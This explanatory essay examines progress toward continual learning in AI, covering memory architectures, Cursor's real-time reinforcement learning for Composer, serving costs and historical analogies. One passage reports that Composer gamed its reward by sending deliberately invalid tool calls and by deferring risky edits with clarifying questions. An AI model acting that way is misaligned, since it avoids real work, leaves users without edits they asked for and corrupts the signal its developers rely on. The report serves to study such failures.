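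There is good reason to keep the remaining attention layers. In Tandon and colleagues' passkey test, a model that combined Gated DeltaNet with window attention found the key in only 7% of texts of 128,000 tokens, no more often than window attention alone. The released designs also lack part of what makes Titans and TTT layers interesting as learners. Behrouz and colleagues point out that those methods use the outer loop to learn a good starting state for the memory, while most matrix memories do not. Still, handling long contexts with less computation helps systems that learn through notes and long histories, so this is progress on learning within a session.

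### Cursor's updates from live use

The best-documented product whose weights change through use is Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out programming tasks. Cursor had first used the approach on Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
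2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, dates the post to March 2026. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that training stays on-policy or nearly so, because stale data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training also reduces forgetting.

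Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and Cursor gives no margins of error, but few other results measure how people responded to a model that had learned from other people's use of it.

Learning from live rewards also taught Composer to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to open a file. Composer learned to send invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The rate of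 editing would have collapsed if engineers had not noticed and changed the reward.

Composer passes the yes-or-no test under the definition used here, because its weights change during deployment and the changes persist. But it learns from its users as a group. The reward signal is noisy and needs large batches, so a single 20-token correction among a billion tokens has almost no influence. If one firm wants dates written in an unusual way, the shared model should not write them that way for everybody. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

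The method also takes little from the papers on memory. Cursor describes ordinary reinforcement learning with fast data collection and deployment, and mentions no neural memory or fast weights. Repeatedly updating one model also doesn't transfer what it has learned to its successor. Cursor based both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, but it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model won't start with what the old one's weights contain, so Cursor will have to train it on saved records or distil the old model into it.

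Composer is a specialised product, and Lawfare found no general-purpose equivalent from an AI lab. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, as Transformer notes, but they have to decide when to train and on what.

### Many users, one set of weights

Cost helps explain why Cursor gives everyone the same weights. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often limits how fast it can run. When 100 users share a model, the chip can read the weights once and produce the next token for all of them, but if each user has a different model, it has to read 100 sets of weights.

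The table is for a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, on hardware that can read 3,200 gigabytes a second. It ignores all other demands on the hardware. The adapter has 0.4% as many weights as the model, as in the earlier LoRA example. The fast weights make up 12% of the model, about their share in the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E.

| Separate for each user | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second, all 100 users |
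|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 20,000 |
| A LoRA adapter | 22 | 14,000 |
| Fast weights | 199 | 1,600 |
| All weights | 1,600 | 200 |

Fully separate models would thus be 100 times as expensive to run and would need 1,600 gigabytes of fast memory just to be ready for use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the problem as worse for Hope than for Titans, because almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session, while Titans changes only its memory module.

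Small adapters avoid most of this cost, which makes Doc-to-LoRA's approach attractive for personal memory. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the provider would need to keep each user's data and retrain the adapter after every major release.

Long contexts already add a similar load, because each user has separate keys and values to read. At Llama-3.1-8B's rate, 16 gigabytes of private weights take as long to read as the keys and values for about 122,000 tokens, and the fast weights in the table correspond to about 14,000 tokens. For users who would otherwise reload a huge history in every session, private weights could mean less data to read, since they stay the same size however much information they store. According to the post, the first uses are therefore likely to be updates that a provider computes in advance and shares among many people, or a model that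 a company pays to keep up to date with its own code and documents, where a thousand employees can share a batch. The cost is a serious obstacle to giving every chatbot user personal weights, but it would not prevent a working method from reaching firms that could pay for it.

### Forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Patel made the weaker prediction that labs would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that partly deserved the name.

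With less than four weeks of the year left, the public evidence is against Douglas's prediction. In June, the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, and methods that change weights still fail to store single corrections safely. A lab could have a better method it hasn't released. "Satisfying" is also a loose standard, and someone who thinks good notes are enough could think today's agents nearly meet it.

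Patel's forecast was more accurate about what companies would release than about what they would call it. Anthropic gave Claude a way to review and reorganise its own notes, which it calls dreaming, and Cursor shipped a model that learns from its users through a method it calls real-time RL. Both count as partial progress, though Cursor is a coding company rather than one of the general-purpose labs Patel had in mind.

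Transformer reported in January 2026 that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. That forecast has no deadline, and people may not be able to tell which papers were the big ones until the problem is solved.

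## Whether the record would differ if one insight were missing

The fourth premise is that the papers would look different if continual learning still depended on one undiscovered idea. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* relies on something like it when it treats recent research as a sign that continual learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

Suppose a steady run of papers has a probability of 95% under granular progress and 80% under one-insight progress. Someone who starts at even odds should then believe in granular progress with probability

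$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The papers fit granular progress very well, but they barely change the odds because they fit the rival almost as well.

Counting each paper as separate evidence would make the case look much stronger. If each of ten papers favoured granular progress by 0.95 to 0.80, multiplying the ratios would give odds of 5.6 to 1, or a probability of 85%. That calculation requires the papers to be independent given the hypothesis, and they aren't. Many come from the same few groups, and they all respond to the same fashionable problem, so if its popularity explains one paper, it largely explains the others.

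### Observations that would discriminate better

More specific evidence can have very different probabilities under the two hypotheses. One example would be results from a fixed test of how well models retain single corrections in their weights, which researchers repeat for each new method. Scores should climb gradually if progress is granular, but stay near the starting level and then jump if one insight is missing. If a gradual climb over five methods has a probability of 60% under granular progress and 15% under the one-insight hypothesis, observing it would raise the probability of granular progress from 50% to 80%. Not observing it would have probabilities of 40% and 85%, and would lower the probability of granular progress from 50% to 32%.

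Nobody has published such a series for methods that change weights. The closest is the rise in board-game scores between July and October 2026, but those models learned through notes.

If one idea is missing, different methods should tend to fail at the same point, whereas several separate gaps should produce different failures. The broadest comparison of methods so far gives mixed evidence. The methods' ranking changed from test to test, which suggests separate weaknesses, but none of them learned more than a minority of the revised facts, which could reflect a shared weakness.

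The fact that new methods build on earlier ones, as in the line from TTT layers through Titans to Hope, does not settle the question either, because researchers who lack the key idea also build on one another's work. Earlier advances in language models show how often a series of partial results has ended in a large step.

### Translation, from attention to the transformer

The first neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length and generated the translation from it. They did especially badly on long sentences, which held too much information for a single vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention, which let the system weight every word of the original by its relevance to the next word of the translation. On English to French, attention raised the BLEU score, a 0-to-100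 measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. An established system without a neural network at its core scored 33.3, so attention closed 58% of the gap in one step.

A year later, in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) added improvements one at a time to a different system, which translated English into German.

| Change | BLEU | Gain |
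|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 11.3 | – |
| Feed in the source sentence backwards | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Dropout, a way to reduce overfitting | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Attention | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| Show the network its previous attention results | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Attend to a small region of the sentence | 19.0 | 0.9 |
| Replace unknown words | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Attention's share of the total gain depends on what counts as one idea. Introducing attention accounted for 29%. Adding its two refinements brings the share to 52%, just over the threshold for one-insight progress. The last change also used attention, to find the source word for each unknown word, and including it brings the share to 72%. Applying the definition to continual learning requires the same choice, such as whether to count Titans and Hope as one idea or two.

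The transformer, introduced in June 2017, removed the recurrent network and kept attention as the way to connect words. On the same English–German test, *Attention Is All You Need* reports a score of 28.4, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier single model. That gain is about a seventh of the total improvement from Luong and colleagues' starting point, though scores from different papers are not exactly comparable. The saving in computation was more striking. The smaller transformer scored 27.3, almost a point above the best earlier combination of models, with about a twenty-third of that combination's training computation.

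Practically every system in the main 2018 news translation competition used a transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). But several of the transformer's inventors soon used some of its parts to build recurrent networks that outperformed it. So in translation, the transformer then looked like a good step in a series. Its importance became clear only when developers trained much larger models.

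### In-context learning before and after GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could already attempt tasks such as translation and summarisation from a suitable prompt, though usually badly. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a similar design but 175 billion weights, up from 1.5 billion. OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3. Given a few examples in the context window, the second largest version, with 13 billion weights, solved about half of two-digit additions, while the largest solved essentially all of them.

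Those scores jumped between the two models because of scale, with no new idea involved. The definitions of granular and one-insight progress don't include scale as a cause. If continual learning arrived in the same way, it might look lumpy to users without requiring a missing insight.

GPT-3 also contributed very little to the later growth in context length. Its window held 2,048 tokens, twice as many as GPT-2's, and in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro's held about 1,000 times as many as GPT-3's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel uses this history as a model for continual learning. The history fits his forecast if the ability is how much a model can learn from context, but fits it less well if the ability is learning from examples at all.

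### Reasoning models

In 2021 Google researchers trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering, which helped with problems such as long addition. In 2022 another Google group found that a large enough model would do this without extra training if the prompt contained a few worked examples. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the 540-billion-weight PaLM model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%.

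OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. That one step closed 70% of the gap between GPT-4o and a perfect score. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model, rose from 16% to 71% on the same competition during reinforcement learning.

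By that measure, reasoning fits the definition of one-insight progress, although more than two years of partial results preceded o1 and the last advance depended on them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed, so the model already had to be able to write useful reasoning steps. In a review of 2025 that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a major new stage of training, in which models develop problem-solving strategies "spontaneously".

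The step to reasoning models looks smaller by a different measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which is a large gain but far smaller than the one they attribute to the transformer.

Partial results came first in all three cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate probabilities from a few cases, would put the chance that they also precede the next large step at $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8$, the figure in the opening example. But three famous successes are a small and biased sample. They show that a large step can follow a run of partial results, but not that one will, because the sample leaves out abilities that improved without any such step.

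### How concentrated algorithmic progress has been

A 2013 survey by Katja Grace covers a broader sample that includes those quieter cases. It looked at chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to the summary in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), improvements in these areas tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years. Karpathy found something similar after rebuilding a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits. Thirty-three years of better algorithms halved its error, and further gains needed more data and computation. He concluded that no single factor was "winning too much".

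But a smooth curve can hide a few large contributions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly language models become more efficient. In all three, the required computation halves about every six to eight months, but the essay argues that they describe different processes. Two are about training and are misleading for separate reasons, while the third is about running a finished model and mostly reflects better distillation.

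Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the training gains to particular innovations. They express each gain as the factor $f$ by which a new method reduces the computation needed for the same result. Most of the changes they tested in small transformers gave less than a factor of two. The move from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers behaved differently, because its benefit grew with scale. If the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-a}$ for the old design and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is the training computation, then

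$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

When $b$ is larger than $a$, the advantage keeps growing. If $a/b$ were 0.7, for example, 10,000 times as much computation would make the advantage 16 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues measured advantages of 8-fold and 29-fold at two levels of performance in their experiments. They estimate advantages of 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

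The total gain that could be reconstructed up to 2023 was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer supplied 72% of it. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, together supplied 88%. Most of this progress therefore came from one insight, even though the transformer had looked like a modest improvement in translation.

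The figure is uncertain, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 estimate is a long extrapolation, and small errors in the exponents change it greatly. Few researchers have worked out how best to train large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The reconstruction is also smaller, by a factor of 6.5, than the 22,000-fold estimate it was meant to explain.

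Progress since the transformer looks more evenly spread. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The data gains came from several practices, such as collecting more of the web and filtering it more cleverly. But the experiments were too small to show the full effect of a change like the transformer, and Patel and Han point out that much design work served to make larger training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reaches a similar view of the whole record, that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data, plus a handful of changes that matter more at larger scale.

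For continual learning, these results mean that small experiments can fail to show whether the decisive idea has already been found. Most of the memory papers tested models with a few billion weights or fewer. One of their methods could have an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's did, and nobody would know until a lab spent heavily on it. In that case no insight would be missing, but progress would still come in steps.

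### What citations can measure

Robin Hanson proposed using citations to test the lumpiness of AI research. If machine learning depended on unusually large advances, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* cites research that divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The resulting distribution is nearly the same in most fields and close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms follow a bell curve. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern but gave no citation data for it.

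The usual pattern is already quite unequal. In a lognormal distribution, the top fraction $p$ of papers receives a share of all citations equal to

$$\Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z_p$ is the point that cuts off its top fraction $p$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithms. With $\sigma = 1.1$, chosen for illustration, the top 10% of papers receive 43% of the citations and the top 1% receive 11%. Many papers matter on this measure, and no single one dominates.

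Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then collect the same share of citations whether it improved a method by 2% or 200%, and every field would produce the same curve however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely and suggested also looking at the value of patents. Even a sound result would describe machine learning in general, so it could set the starting odds for continual learning but could not replace direct tests of it.

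### A few major papers

Karpathy's estimate falls between the two hypotheses. Transformer presents it as the number of big papers the field still needs to reach continual learning, but his remark was less specific. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he was criticising reinforcement learning, which rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts went well. Karpathy had seen early papers on this kind of review, expected a major update to training algorithms, and thought the field needed "three or four or five more".

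Elsewhere in the conversation, he discussed continual learning and said that models have nothing like the process in sleep that turns a day's experience into lasting knowledge. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, write its own training examples and distil them into a small set of personal weights. One obstacle is that a model's reflections on the same chapter of a book are very similar, so training on too many of them makes the model worse.

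If four papers each supplied a quarter of the gain, progress would be neither granular nor the result of one insight. This middle case also weakens the evidence from the run of papers. Suppose granular progress, a few major papers and one insight start out equally likely, and would produce such a run with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%. After seeing the run, their probabilities would be 36%, 34% and 30%, close to where they started.

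Karpathy based his forecasts on intuition from about 15 years in the field, in which he had seen two or three "seismic shifts". At that rate, three to five more would take at least 15 years. He expected agents to work like capable employees in about ten years, so he presumably had smaller steps in mind or expected the shifts to come faster.

### Results that labs keep to themselves

Published papers are not a fair sample of what researchers know. After Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas made optimistic statements about continual learning in 2025, *Transformer* reported that some people online wondered whether Anthropic had results the rest of the field lacked. Karpathy said he had seen no one convincingly show that the new ideas worked at the scale of a leading lab, but added that the labs are fairly closed.

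Secrecy weakens the fourth premise because a lab has more reason to hide an idea that provides most of an ability than one that raises a score by half a point. Published papers would then contain mostly small improvements even if somebody had already found the large one, so the lack of a breakthrough in them is weak evidence that none exists.

To earn much from a secret method, a company has to release products that use it, which limits how long the method can stay secret. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described a working alternative about four months after o1's release. A company might keep a solution to continual learning secret for longer if it used the solution only for internal research.

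### Papers that circle a problem

Research on forgetting shows that a field can publish steadily without getting much closer to its goal. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that researchers overlooked how much scale would help because they often studied networks of only a few layers trained on many tasks. A little-known paper from 1993 had already reported that training on related tasks beforehand reduced forgetting. In Lampinen's account, the biggest reduction came decades later, from large pretrained models built for other purposes.

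Early work on agents followed a similar course. Karpathy recalls that, after programs learned to play Atari games in about 2013, much of the field spent several years on reinforcement learning in games. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned almost nothing, because random clicking rarely earned a reward. Such agents became practical only when researchers could build them on language models, which could already interpret much of what was on the screen. A count of papers on agents in 2016 would not have shown that the necessary ingredient was coming from another field.

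Both efforts produced useful methods. Developers now use replay, limits on how far a model may drift, and reinforcement learning to train language models, though the partial remedies did not solve the problem they were meant for. The fast weights and sparse updates in the recent memory papers could likewise become components of a system whose main idea comes from elsewhere.

### Many small steps in a short time

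Granular progress can still be fast. If continual learning needs 20 more improvements, and researchers make them one after another at six months each, the work would take ten years. If automated research made each step ten times as fast, it would take one year, and people would have little time to learn from the weak versions. Kokotajlo expects a speed-up of this sort.

Some improvements would be easier to automate than others. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past gains in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could filter a collection in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such a process but not stop it from accelerating.

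Computing power is a further limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only up to the level that the available training computation can support. If that computation could support algorithms twice as good as today's, a sudden tenfold improvement would at first have the effect of only a twofold one, and the rest of the gain would require more chips.

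The same limit affects the search for a decisive idea. Automated researchers could run thousands of small experiments on memory and forgetting, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look modest or even harmful in such experiments. A search that kept whatever worked best in small models would speed up steady improvement but could discard the most important innovation.
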